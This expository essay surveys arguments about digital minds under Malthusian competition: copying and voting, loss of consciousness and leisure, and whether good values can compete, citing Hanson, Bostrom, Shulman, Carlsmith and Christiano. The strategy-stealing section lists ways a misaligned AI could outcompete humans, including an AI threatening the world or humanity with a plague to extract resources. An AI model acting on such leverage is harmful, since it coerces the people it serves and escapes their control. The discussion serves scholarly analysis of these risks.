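An endowment might also no longer be enough to run a mind if other families' copies bid up the price of electricity beyond what $1,000 a year can cover. An endowment that included a share of a power station would be safer than one held in cash. The rule also doesn't protect human wages, because the copies can still look for work, and a mind that lives on its investments can afford to work for very little.

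### The dream time

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), Hanson argues that incomes far above subsistence are a brief exception in history. The title refers to the Aboriginal Australian dreamtime, an age in which the world received its laws and symbols. He writes that people today are rich enough to live long, happy lives while acting on false beliefs and on values that do little to help them reproduce. He argues that their distant ancestors were too poor to live this way and that their distant descendants will be too.

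Copyable minds would speed this up, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^70, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy, in about 23,000 years, and by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years. Hanson concludes that income cannot keep rising at this rate. Population can keep rising for longer than current birth rates suggest, because groups such as the Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons grow much faster than the societies around them. In time such groups would outgrow the economy, and income per person would fall to near subsistence.

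The comparison with atoms supports a limit on population better than it supports a limit on income. Every mind needs some matter and energy, but people value some things that need very little matter, such as a better song, so the value an atom can provide might keep rising for a long time. A crowded population could therefore have barely enough energy to survive and still have excellent music. Hanson expects these descendants to be "basically happy". Bostrom thinks nobody knows, since competition might favour some other state of mind.

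Hanson allows one exception, that "strong central controls" might prevent the fall in incomes. A reader replied beneath the essay that some controls are likely, because whoever governs a place will restrict reproduction once it causes problems. Other places might contain creatures that don't want to reproduce. But the places without limits on reproduction would fill up, and in time most minds would live there. Average income could then be close to subsistence even if the places with limits stayed rich. How long they stayed rich would depend on whether they could protect their property from crowded neighbours.

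In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses another possibility, that people's successors will keep the preferences that make small families common today. Assadi shares Hanson's worry that the modern era may be a short break between two Malthusian periods. But values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and an AI would not have to die. It could also correct errors in its stored goals, or return to an earlier version of itself if its goals shifted.

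Bostrom agrees that digital minds could make copying errors extremely rare, but thinks this would not be enough to keep the population small. Some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, so a mind that wants to multiply can exist without any copying error. Suppose one such mind lives among a billion others that never copy themselves. If it and its copies double in number every year, they outnumber the rest after 30 years, or after a month if they double every day. Stable preferences would keep the population small only if every original mind wanted to limit copying, or if AIs with stable goals enforced a limit on those that did not.

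The strongest reply to Hanson is that biological humans would take many generations to return to subsistence. Birth rates in many rich countries are now below replacement, and the failed forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s show how far off the timing of a Malthusian prediction can be. Assadi adds that fast technological change protects people from selection, because the practices that give an advantage keep changing before any one of them can take over. A society would therefore have a long time to notice the problem and agree on rules. Free copying would remove that delay, so the rules would have to be in place before the first large populations of digital minds existed.

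Hanson returned to his essay almost fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*. He still thought weak selection had let people's behaviour become less suited to survival. But he admitted he had thought little about how conditions might change within the dream time, or how painful the return of strong selection might be.

### Votes for copies

Suppose ten million people are about to hold an election in which digital minds can legally vote. If one digital mind's copies doubled every day, there would be more than 16 million after 24 days, probably all with the same opinions. Another reader of *Superintelligence 17* listed three common beliefs that would then conflict: that everyone should be able to vote, that almost everyone should be able to reproduce, and that nobody should be able to buy an election.

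Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds were a large majority, democratic principles would entitle them to control both transfer payments and the system of property rights. They could vote themselves an income that no government could pay, or repeal the rule that their creators must endow them. Unlimited copying would therefore undermine both equal votes and guaranteed welfare, which a limit on copying could preserve.

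A society could also keep votes and welfare for humans only. One reader of *Superintelligence 17* expected people to refuse to recognise digital minds as persons, partly because it would be so inconvenient. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans. They propose a principle of *substrate non-discrimination*: if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever material they run on.

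This principle still permits limits on copying if humans would accept the same limits in the same position. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a reactor. Governments would surely restrict this, since otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt the welfare system. They might issue a fixed number of permits or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might also make them share one vote with their duplicates. Similar rules for digital minds would therefore not be unfair discrimination.

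Under vote-sharing, a mind that made three copies would keep a quarter of a vote and give a quarter to each copy. The group's total would stay at one vote, so copying would no longer be a way to gain power. But two equally capable minds could have very different shares of a vote because of what their ancestors did. Hanson has suggested giving more votes to minds that run on faster computers. This would stop anyone from winning an election with many slow, cheap copies, but it would favour minds that could afford to run fast.

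Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose a longer list of tentative rules in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They say that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. A universal basic income would also need rules on reproduction, even in the short run. The law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, even though they would have the same moral status as other minds, so that nobody would gain by making them.

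Bostrom and Shulman do not think consent is enough to protect the copies. One unusually compliant mind might agree to poor conditions and then copy itself millions of times to meet demand for such workers. They therefore want rules against creating minds whose lives would not be good enough. Enforcing these rules would mean inspecting private computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report any crime and then erase its own memory of everything else.

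A different approach is to make sure that most of the new voters want to keep the rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans' rights and property. This arrangement might last a long time if each generation designed the next in the same way. But they recognise that it may be wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it accepts an arrangement, just as many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be loyal.

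*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the 2023 list as too conservative and too human in its assumptions. In the critic's view, the list tries to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the Declaration's basic categories will no longer apply. The objection has force for voting, because equal votes require a way to count persons. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is another instance, a million identical copies might be entitled to one vote and one basic income between them. The copies would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences, and lawmakers would have to decide when they had become separate people.

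## How competition could remove consciousness and enjoyment

A digital mind that earns just enough to pay for its hardware cannot spend anything on activities that do not raise its earnings. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two possible outcomes. Minds could hand over their abilities to outside services until no conscious being is left, or they could stay conscious but do nothing except work.

### The mindless outsourcers

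The first scenario begins with complete uploads. As neuroscience improves, engineers learn to isolate single abilities, such as arithmetic or speech, and to connect a module from one mind to modules from others. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and earns more, so the standard spreads. An upload that needs to do accounts can rent arithmetic from a specialist firm, so it stops maintaining its own. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Finally it hires an executive module, which examines its goals and manages its affairs better than the upload could.

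Suppose a complete mind costs $1,000 a year to run, including $50 for arithmetic, $250 for language and $300 for making decisions. Rented modules do each job for a tenth of the price because many customers share them. Renting arithmetic cuts the yearly cost to $955, also renting language cuts it to $730, and renting decision-making as well cuts it to $460. An upload that keeps all its own abilities must then compete for work against rivals that cost less than half as much to run. Bostrom compares such uploads to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans.

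No single purchase clearly removes the person. Somebody who uses a calculator is as conscious as before. But after enough purchases, little remains of the upload except a list of goals, a bank account and some contracts. People have never faced this choice, because nobody can replace part of their brain with a better one they rent. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) lists the inability to become mindless outsourcers among the human limits that technology may remove.

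The scenario depends on modules separating cleanly. Bostrom accepts that a mathematics module might work only with a particular language module, and both only with a particular executive module. The most efficient mind might then still resemble a human one. He sees no strong reason to count on this, because the human design may be best only for brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains.

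An upload that valued its own consciousness could also tell the executive module to preserve it. Some uploads might lose consciousness by mistake because they did not know which abilities it depended on. Better science could prevent that, but it would not help uploads that understood the danger, stayed conscious at extra expense and then lost their work to cheaper rivals.

The 2014 book adds that the process need not start with uploads, since engineers might build AIs from scratch that never resembled a brain. Pleasure and pain might disappear too. They motivate animals, but a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit *utility function*, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is.

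### All work and no fun

In the other scenario, every mind stays conscious. Bostrom lists things that people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, dancing, conversation and scientific discovery. These tastes once helped people leave descendants, but under new conditions the minds that multiply fastest might be those that do dull, repetitive work without pause to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

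This scenario needs fewer assumptions. It requires only that the work lost to time spent on enjoyment outweighs any resulting improvement in work, and that competition is strong enough for the difference to matter. It doesn't depend on anyone taking a mind apart or on any theory of consciousness being true.

### How a small handicap compounds

Even a small difference in reproduction can eventually let agents that only work outnumber those that enjoy leisure. Suppose that 99% of agents enjoy some leisure, that the other 1% only work, and that in each generation the leisure-loving agents leave 1% fewer successors per head than the workers. The ratio of leisure-loving agents to workers starts at 99 and falls to 99 × 0.99^n after n generations. The two groups are equal in size after ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.99, or about 457, generations.

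| Generations | Leisure-loving share | Time at one day per generation | Time at 30 years per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | – | – |
| 100 | 97% | 3 months | 3,000 years |
| 250 | 89% | 8 months | 7,500 years |
| 457 | 50% | 15 months | 13,700 years |
| 700 | 8% | 23 months | 21,000 years |
| 914 | 1% | 2.5 years | 27,400 years |

The early part of the decline is easy to miss. After 100 generations, the leisure-loving majority has lost less than two percentage points.

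A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, the next session of the online reading group on Bostrom's book, gave a similar example in which almost everyone makes one copy of themselves a year, but 1% of people make an extra copy every tenth year. If every copy does the same and nobody dies, the majority grows 1,024-fold in a decade and the minority 1,536-fold. The minority becomes as large as the majority in a little over a century.

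These calculations assume that the handicap never changes, that successors always inherit their predecessors' tastes, and that nobody protects the slower group. If leisure-loving agents owned enough property to live on, they could leave fewer successors and still survive. If the handicap were 0.1% instead of 1%, the groups would become equal in size after about 4,600 generations, or 12.6 years if a generation lasts a day. If rest makes workers better at their jobs, there may be no handicap at all. The next section covers arguments that good values need not create a handicap.

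The boldest assumption is that a generation lasts one day. Once copies have filled the spare computers, a new mind must wait for more hardware or replace an existing mind. Daily generations are plausible if one firm owns all the hardware and replaces its workers each morning with copies of the previous day's best, but a generation could last far longer if minds own the computers they run on.

### Two senses of being outcompeted

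Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A type of agent may die out, or it may survive while its share of all resources shrinks towards zero. In the second case, its numbers and wealth could still grow.

Suppose eudaemonic agents and their rivals start with equal wealth, and the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 5% a year while their rivals' grows by 10%. After 200 years, the eudaemonic agents are about 17,000 times richer than they were, but they own less than 0.01% of the total.

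Bostrom counts this outcome as a disaster too, because he compares it with the best that could have been done with the same resources. Someone living among the eudaemonic agents might find this strange, since their community has never been so rich. People who think it is no loss when a happy person never comes into existence will compare the outcome with the past instead, and may see great progress.

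But they still have a practical reason to worry about the shrinking share. A group that owns a ten-thousandth of the world's wealth depends on everyone else continuing to respect its property.

### Whether art, play and humour could survive as signals

Evolution sometimes favors traits that look wasteful. A peacock's tail is heavy and easy for predators to see, and biologists explain it as a *costly signal*. A weak bird could not grow one, so the tail is reliable evidence of strength. Some psychologists likewise explain human art, music and wit as hard-to-fake evidence of intelligence and health. If digital minds also needed to impress partners, employers or allies, these activities could be worth the resources they use.

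One of Bostrom's three doubts about this hope is that digital minds may reproduce by copying, which would remove courtship as a reason for display. They would still need to win over employers and allies.

He also expects that minds may be able to inspect one another directly. An employer could check whether an upload was clever and loyal by examining its records and internal states, or by testing a copy for a week, which may be cheaper and more accurate than judging its jokes. Displays such as humor would still be useful where minds refused inspection, perhaps to protect secrets, or where an inspector could not be sure that the program it examined was the one actually running.

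The third doubt is that displays can persist without having any value. A rich clan of digital minds could prove its wealth by using a power station to run a pointless calculation. This would work as a signal because it would be expensive and hard to fake, but nobody would enjoy it.

*Superintelligence 18* notes that many human behaviours already seem to be inefficient signals, and asks why they persist. One participant replied that a liking for art and play might, like the use of contraception, already be a disadvantage that selection has not had time to remove. If so, its survival today is weak evidence of whether it would survive among minds that reproduce much faster and can edit their own tastes.

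Another participant offered a more hopeful explanation, based on the idea that much of education serves to show employers that a student will conform. Such a signal is hard to replace with an easier one, because the first people to try the new method look like nonconformists. A demanding custom could therefore outlast better alternatives, and a society that expected everyone to play music might keep its music. But the same mechanism would preserve a tedious ritual just as well, and it would stop working if employers could measure conformity directly.

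### Whether maximally efficient work would be pleasant

A life of nothing but work might not be so bad if the work were enjoyable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom first looks at how people feel today. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people feel various good and bad emotions, the balance of good over bad is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1.

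He thinks these figures are a poor guide to the future, even though uploads might be free of hunger, illness and pain. Owners could adjust an upload's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, so its mood would depend much more on the owner's choice than on its circumstances. In an unregulated market, owners would choose whatever mood produced the most output, so whether uploads enjoyed their lives would depend on which mood that was.

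People in most times and occupations seem to have been at least moderately happy, which might suggest that happiness helps people function. But moods that helped hunter-gatherers need not help edited minds in a data centre. Bostrom also considers the possibility that cheerfulness spread because it made people popular, by signalling that they were healthy, well liked and confident about the future. If so, evolution made people happier than their practical tasks required, and the extra happiness would last only as long as it still impressed others.

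The most productive mood could be anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom imagines a worker who feels like a runner on a steep treadmill, with a clock showing 49 years until the next break, when the worker will die. He thinks such a world could be far worse than the poverty Malthus described. The best mood for most jobs might instead be "joyful eagerness". Virtual surroundings take few resources to create, so uploads could work in mountain palaces or beside blue lagoons. Bostrom does not say which outcome is more likely.

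When the reading group discussed this question, one participant said that poor uploads would not resemble slaves because, although they would work long hours, they would have no pain, hunger or sickness unless they wanted them. Another replied that workers who cared about beautiful surroundings would lose out to workers who gave all their attention to the job. A further reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting, but this protects only the comforts that barely reduce a worker's competitiveness.

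Selection gives a better reason to expect contented workers, since employers could copy the few people willing to work endlessly. One participant doubted that human minds would work for free, because evolution has made pure altruism rare. Another replied that the employer might be the worker's own clan of copies, and the worker would then in effect be helping close relatives.

Even so, a worker can be willing to work without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown in rats that the brain handles "wanting" and "liking" separately. Some kinds of stimulation make a rat eat more without increasing the facial reactions that indicate pleasure. An employer needs only the wanting, so if engineers could produce it without the liking, and the liking used computing power, competition would favour workers who were driven but joyless.

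Bostrom suggests that somebody should be able to step in if the world drifts towards dystopia, and that minds should have a way to end their existence if life becomes permanently worse than death. An employer might prefer workers without that option, so the law would probably have to guarantee it. He also notes that a world of happy workers could still be deeply objectionable on other grounds, though moral theories disagree about which.

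### Alexander and Hanson on a world of work

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is more pessimistic. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he says he is "pretty sure" that Malthusian competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, removes everything that does not directly maximise output. Family, art and hobbies would disappear, and perhaps consciousness too. Agents that occasionally gave up some profit for a principle would soon die out.

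In a longer essay published later the same month, Alexander pictures this kind of competition as the god Moloch and explains why this outcome has not happened yet. People have had spare resources, and companies have had to please human customers and workers. Exploitation has also had physical limits, since a slave-owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would get less work out of them. Alexander expects technology to weaken all these protections, because a digital worker needs no food and a machine economy needs no human customers or staff.

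He does offer one faint hope, in the half of the Disneyland post that he labels "crackpottery". An economy of tiny, fast agents that always did the profitable thing might follow laws as regular as those of physics. Patterns in its activity might then start to copy themselves, evolve, and eventually think, much as life on Earth arose from chemistry. But the idea gives no reason to expect such minds, and they wouldn't help the beings who had already disappeared.

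Hanson gives the most detailed account of a world like this in *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of uploads, which he calls ems. Most of them work very long hours at subsistence wages, but according to the book's website, "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson compares his readers to parents who are thinking of disowning a child. He advises them to study their descendants' lives closely before deciding, including what those descendants enjoy and take pride in. He adds that farmers often disapproved of industrial life.

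*Choices*, a chapter of the same book, gives a reason to distrust first reactions. It describes a study in which people evaluating possible societies of 2050 cared most about whether future people would be honest, warm and friendly, and little about pleasure, poverty or freedom. Hanson suggests that people use such judgements partly to show that they respect current norms. Readers who dislike the em world may therefore do so because it breaks those norms, not because its inhabitants fare badly. This is a fair warning, but it applies equally to approval, and it does not show that ems would fare well.

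Alexander reviewed the book and agreed with most of its forecast, but not its tone. He pictured a range of possible worlds, from ems with some leisure, to ems with none, to an economy in which no humans take part. Employers could remove workers' sexual desire and give them the digital equivalent of stimulants, until they thought only about the task in front of them. He saw almost no difference between that world and one without any people.

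In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that this view undervalues how human minds work. Breaks make workers more productive. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who build good relationships often do better than those who focus only on the immediate task. Because these habits helped people compete in the past, he expects employers to adapt them before trying to design a mind from scratch. He also points out that Alexander has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, and that people tend to admire workaholics.

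In the book, Hanson cites research that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute of work, while rest restores about 1% per minute. Workers would therefore need to rest for roughly a tenth of the day. But an employer could avoid most of this rest by saving a mind just after a holiday, running a thousand copies of it for a day, deleting them, and starting again from the saved version. Every copy would remember the holiday and feel rested, but almost no workers would be resting at any moment, so the need for rest would preserve little actual leisure.

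A reader commenting on Hanson's reply argues that an em that does the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry, because its owner could copy it without limit. Researchers could license such improvements for a share of the wages, so many would look for them. Habits that help a human mind today would survive only until somebody found a substitute that used less processing power.

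Much of the disagreement is about timing. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two by ordinary clocks, though it would feel like thousands of years to fast-running ems, and he says he can offer no long-term assurances. He claims that early ems would need something like ordinary human minds, which is plausible because they would begin as copies of human minds that nobody yet knew how to redesign. Alexander and Bostrom are asking about the end of the process, when that redesign may be complete.

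Hanson's optimism also requires that ems have experiences. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, makes this objection in an Econlib review (2016). Hanson says he will leave the philosophy of mind aside, but Caplan argues that Hanson quietly assumes ems are as human as his readers and builds the whole book on that assumption.

### Whether competence requires consciousness

The weakest premise in the outsourcing scenario is that a mind can lose consciousness and still do its job. Competition would remove consciousness only if unconscious minds could do the same work more cheaply.

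Some human abilities work without awareness. Lawrence Weiskrantz and other psychologists studied patients with *blindsight*, who have damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision. These patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess, they can point to objects there far more accurately than chance would predict. However, they usually perform worse than people with normal sight, and they rarely act on what they detect unless somebody prompts them. So blindsight shows that some perception can occur without awareness, but not that a whole mind could function without it.

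Theories of consciousness disagree about whether an intelligent machine would be conscious. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system. On this theory, two machines could behave identically while only one was conscious, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on features of living bodies, such as their constant work to keep themselves alive, and that intelligence can exist without consciousness.

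If either view is right, a system can easily be competent without being conscious. But the disaster would then happen earlier than Bostrom describes, because even a perfect upload would be unconscious before it outsourced anything. Hanson's ems could not enjoy their lives either.

*Functionalists* hold that a mind is conscious because of what its parts do, whatever they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a version of this view by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that behave exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour cannot change, so if their consciousness faded, they would keep insisting that they saw bright red while experiencing something much duller. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the experience would remain.

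That argument applies to a faithful upload, whose parts do everything the original parts did, but not to a redesigned one. Competition rewards only the final output, so a firm that needs correct accounts has no reason to preserve the steps by which a human accountant reaches them.

*Global workspace theory*, a leading functionalist theory, suggests how consciousness might survive redesign. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when one of them gains access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts that information to all the others. An arrangement like this may be useful to any agent that must combine many kinds of knowledge to choose one action. If so, efficient minds would keep it. But the workspace holds little information at a time, and engineers who could connect modules with much faster links might find a design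 without this bottleneck.

*Illusionists*, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, deny that the mind has a private inner quality that could vanish while everything else stayed the same. They think a mind that monitors itself, cares about outcomes and responds to harm isn't missing anything. Bostrom's worry would still make sense to them, but as a question about which of these functions would survive competition.

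Recent experiments have not settled the dispute. The Cogitate Consortium, which includes supporters of rival theories, tested predictions of global workspace theory and integrated information theory on 256 people and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Some predictions of each theory held, but important ones failed. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derive a list of features from several theories, such as a shared workspace or a model of the system's own attention, and check which of them an AI has. The more it has, the more seriously people should take the possibility that it is conscious. The method cannot show that a highly capable system must have any of these features.

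There is some evidence that training for competence can produce self-monitoring. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, describes inserting patterns that represent particular concepts into the internal activity of the company's models and asking whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, although nobody had trained it to do this. Lindsey does not conclude that the model has experiences. The result makes it a little more likely that useful minds will keep some of the functions that certain theories associate with consciousness. But the low success rate also shows that a model can be very capable with only unreliable access to its own states.

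AI agents already complete research tasks that would take a skilled person hours. If they are unconscious, a large part of human competence is possible without consciousness, which supports Bostrom's premise. If they are conscious, consciousness may be easier to produce and harder to lose than he feared, but how we treat them becomes an urgent moral question. Nobody yet knows which is true. The all-work-and-no-fun scenario does not depend on the answer, because even a mind that had to be conscious to work would not have to enjoy working.

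## Whether good values are a handicap in competition

In Bostrom's scenario, tireless workers outcompete minds that spend part of each day on enjoyment. But a mind that values enjoyment could work as hard as its rivals while the competition lasts and use what it wins for enjoyment afterwards. If that plan works, good values are almost no handicap in competition.

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. Most workers today combine these roles, because they work for their own welfare. AI could separate them by earning money and defending property on a person's behalf, then handing over the proceeds for the person to spend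 on a slow and inefficient life.

Carlsmith expects that machines will eventually do almost every job more efficiently than people, including those of priests and poets. Human values could still compete if capable AIs acted on them. He admits this picture is odd because it treats values as something people can separate from themselves and give to a machine.

An *alignment tax* is the disadvantage that comes from making an AI pursue good ends. Part of it is extra engineering work, because goodness is harder to measure than clicks on a website. Another part comes from the ends themselves, since an AI that refuses to lie has fewer options than one that lies. Carlsmith asks whether AIs with good values would still lose if engineers eliminated the extra engineering work.

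### Expanding first and enjoying later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, imagined two civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to making people happy.

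Both sides would send self-replicating probes, machines that land in a new star system, build more probes from local material and launch them. Each probe would already carry an AI, star maps and a vast technical library. An instruction to create happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion to this data. The data would make up a small part of the probe's mass compared with its engines, shielding and factory, so the instruction might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.

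By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, a distance that a probe near the speed of light covers in less than four days.

If a galaxy belongs to whoever arrives first, four days could decide who gets it, but a collision with a grain of dust or a slightly longer gap between two stars would delay a probe by far more. Each race would therefore be close to a coin toss, and the Eudaimonians would win about half. Shulman notes that an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe owned entirely by the Eudaimonians.

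The argument also depends on the race ending, because even a small handicap produces a lag that grows with distance. If there were unclaimed galaxies forever in every direction, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind after travelling a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them. But space is expanding, which carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to reach. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, even for a traveller at the speed of light. At that distance the Eudaimonians would be only 0.015 light-years behind.

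The probes must also preserve the original goals of the expansion. Animals pass on their genes with frequent errors, but a computer can store several copies of its goals and compare them. Suppose the chance of an error at a given place in any one copy is one in a million. With three copies and a majority vote, an error survives only if two copies fail at the same place, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in 10^17. This *error correction* works if the copies fail independently. It would not help against an enemy who altered all of them, or against a mistake in the original goals.

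Hanson, whose own model of colonisation is much bleaker, replied to Shulman that the plan could work. A group that controlled much of the frontier at the start could end up with much of the resources nobody had burned. But it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a place for its own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

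Competition on Earth has no natural end, unlike a race to settle space, which ends when the farthest reachable galaxy is settled. A company that waited until it had no rivals before letting its owners enjoy their wealth might wait forever. Delaying enjoyment works on Earth only if the owners can at some point stop competing and keep what they have, which depends on the law.

### Why selection might favour patience

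In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on space travel. He rejects the common belief that natural selection favours selfishness. He argues that anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has a motive to survive, gather resources and hold off rivals. So a person who wants to fill the universe with happy people should behave for a long time much like a person who wants to fill it with copies of himself.

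Christiano gives two reasons why history seems to contradict this. Animals do not plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them expand only by giving them drives that led to expansion. And parents cannot copy their values into their children, so long-term plans often end when the planner dies. Machines could plan for distant goals and copy their values into their successors.

Christiano thinks selection would then favour patience. If one investor reinvests everything and another spends part of the income, the first eventually holds almost all of their combined wealth through compounding, as the eudaemonic agents' rivals did in the previous section. Most influence would therefore end up with those who had cared most about the long run. Christiano expects their wishes to be fairly altruistic, because people tend to think about the far future in a more public-spirited way than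 about the near future.

The step from patience to altruism is weaker, because someone who wanted a distant future full of monuments to his own family would be just as patient as an altruist. Christiano calls this an empirical question he is not well placed to answer, and says his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states the general principle behind these arguments. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that gains about as much. The influence must be *flexible*, meaning that people can decide later what to do with it. The name comes from game theory, where the first player can sometimes copy any plan that would have won the game for the second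 player.

The usual example of an AI with a bad goal is the *paperclip maximiser*, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should do as well as the AI, and humans would end up with 99% of the influence.

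Christiano writes that the assumption "isn't really true", but that it is close enough to be a useful starting point. He lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be that people might learn to build smart AIs without learning to give them the right goals. Several others would remain even if that problem were solved:

- The AI might save more. If it invests everything in future influence while humans invest a tenth of what they have, its share rises from 1% to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. Christiano thinks this advantage would occur only once, and that the majority could win some of it back by taxing savers.
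- A minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. The majority could not copy that strategy.
- Humans need food and a healthy environment, so an AI could threaten them with a plague. But machines need power and complex infrastructure, so the weakness might turn out to be theirs.
- A simple ideology may be easier to spread than a subtle set of values, even among humans.

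A large majority also has an option besides copying, because it can forbid the minority's strategy and enforce the ban.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, raised a different objection in the comments. An AI that defers to its owner may inherit the owner's mistakes, and people cannot steal a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't need to understand the details and could simply ask the AI to make money and keep the owner in control of it. Dai was not satisfied, because some of Christiano's earlier proposals described AIs that carried out much narrower requests. A rival AI without an owner would have no such limits. If obedience always makes an AI less competent, good values are a handicap even when the AI works as designed.

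### Contests that agreement can fix

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can harm good values. One is a negative-sum contest, which leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, for example, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. The other is a failure of strategy-stealing, in which someone gains an advantage because of what they value. He thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch does not separate the two clearly enough, although they need different remedies.

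Suppose two civilisations compete for 100 units of resources. Expanding slowly burns 5% of the resources a civilisation reaches, and expanding fast burns 40%. If both choose the same speed, each reaches half. If they differ, the fast one reaches 80 units and the slow one 20. The table shows what a civilisation has left to use.

| Its own choice | If its rival is slow | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
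| Slow | 47.5 | 19 |
| Fast | 48 | 30 |

A civilisation keeps more by expanding fast, whatever its rival does. So both expand fast, and each ends up with 30 units instead of the 47.5 it would have had if both had gone slowly. Both would welcome a treaty that held them to the slow speed, if each could check that the other was obeying it. Carlsmith is optimistic that many such contests can be avoided, because no participant wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

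An agreement like this works between the Eudaimonians and a paperclip maximiser because both want resources left over at the end, but it fails if one side doesn't care what is left.

### Locust-like values

The hardest case is an agent with *locust-like values*, an idea Carlsmith takes from Shulman. Such an agent cares only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximiser would not do this, because it needs the matter for paperclips. The treaty in the example offers 47.5 units of unburned resources, which a locust-like agent does not want. Carlsmith compares bargaining with such an agent to cooperating with a leopard.

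He concedes that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he was free to pick whichever values would be most dangerous. Some possible values almost certainly have an advantage over good ones, but a world might never produce them. He also sees pressure toward them, because an agent that starts to want growth for its own sake may compete slightly better than one that wants growth for some further purpose. Partial locusts could therefore appear long before complete ones. He later regretted the word "locusts", because it describes beings who might be intelligent and perhaps conscious as pests.

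*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) shows how selection could produce such values at the frontier of space. In its model, colonists travel from star to star and send out new probes from each. Whoever reaches an empty star system first gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The model leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend a star system against later arrivals.

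Suppose one probe in a hundred survives the journey. A colony that waits until it has 1,000 probes will found ten new colonies, while a colony that launches as soon as it has 100 will found only one, but further ahead. The hasty colony's descendants gain more ground with each generation, until they are the only ones left at the frontier. Hanson's general result is that, in a stable frontier, only one of all the probes launched from each star survives to found a new colony, and colonists trade any further gain in numbers for speed.

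Hanson compares this colonization to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up if they keep their ancestors' values, so few stay to build anything lasting. What they leave behind could still be valuable to someone more patient. Hanson says perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis is that he hardly considers slower waves of colonists with different values, who could live on what the first wave left.

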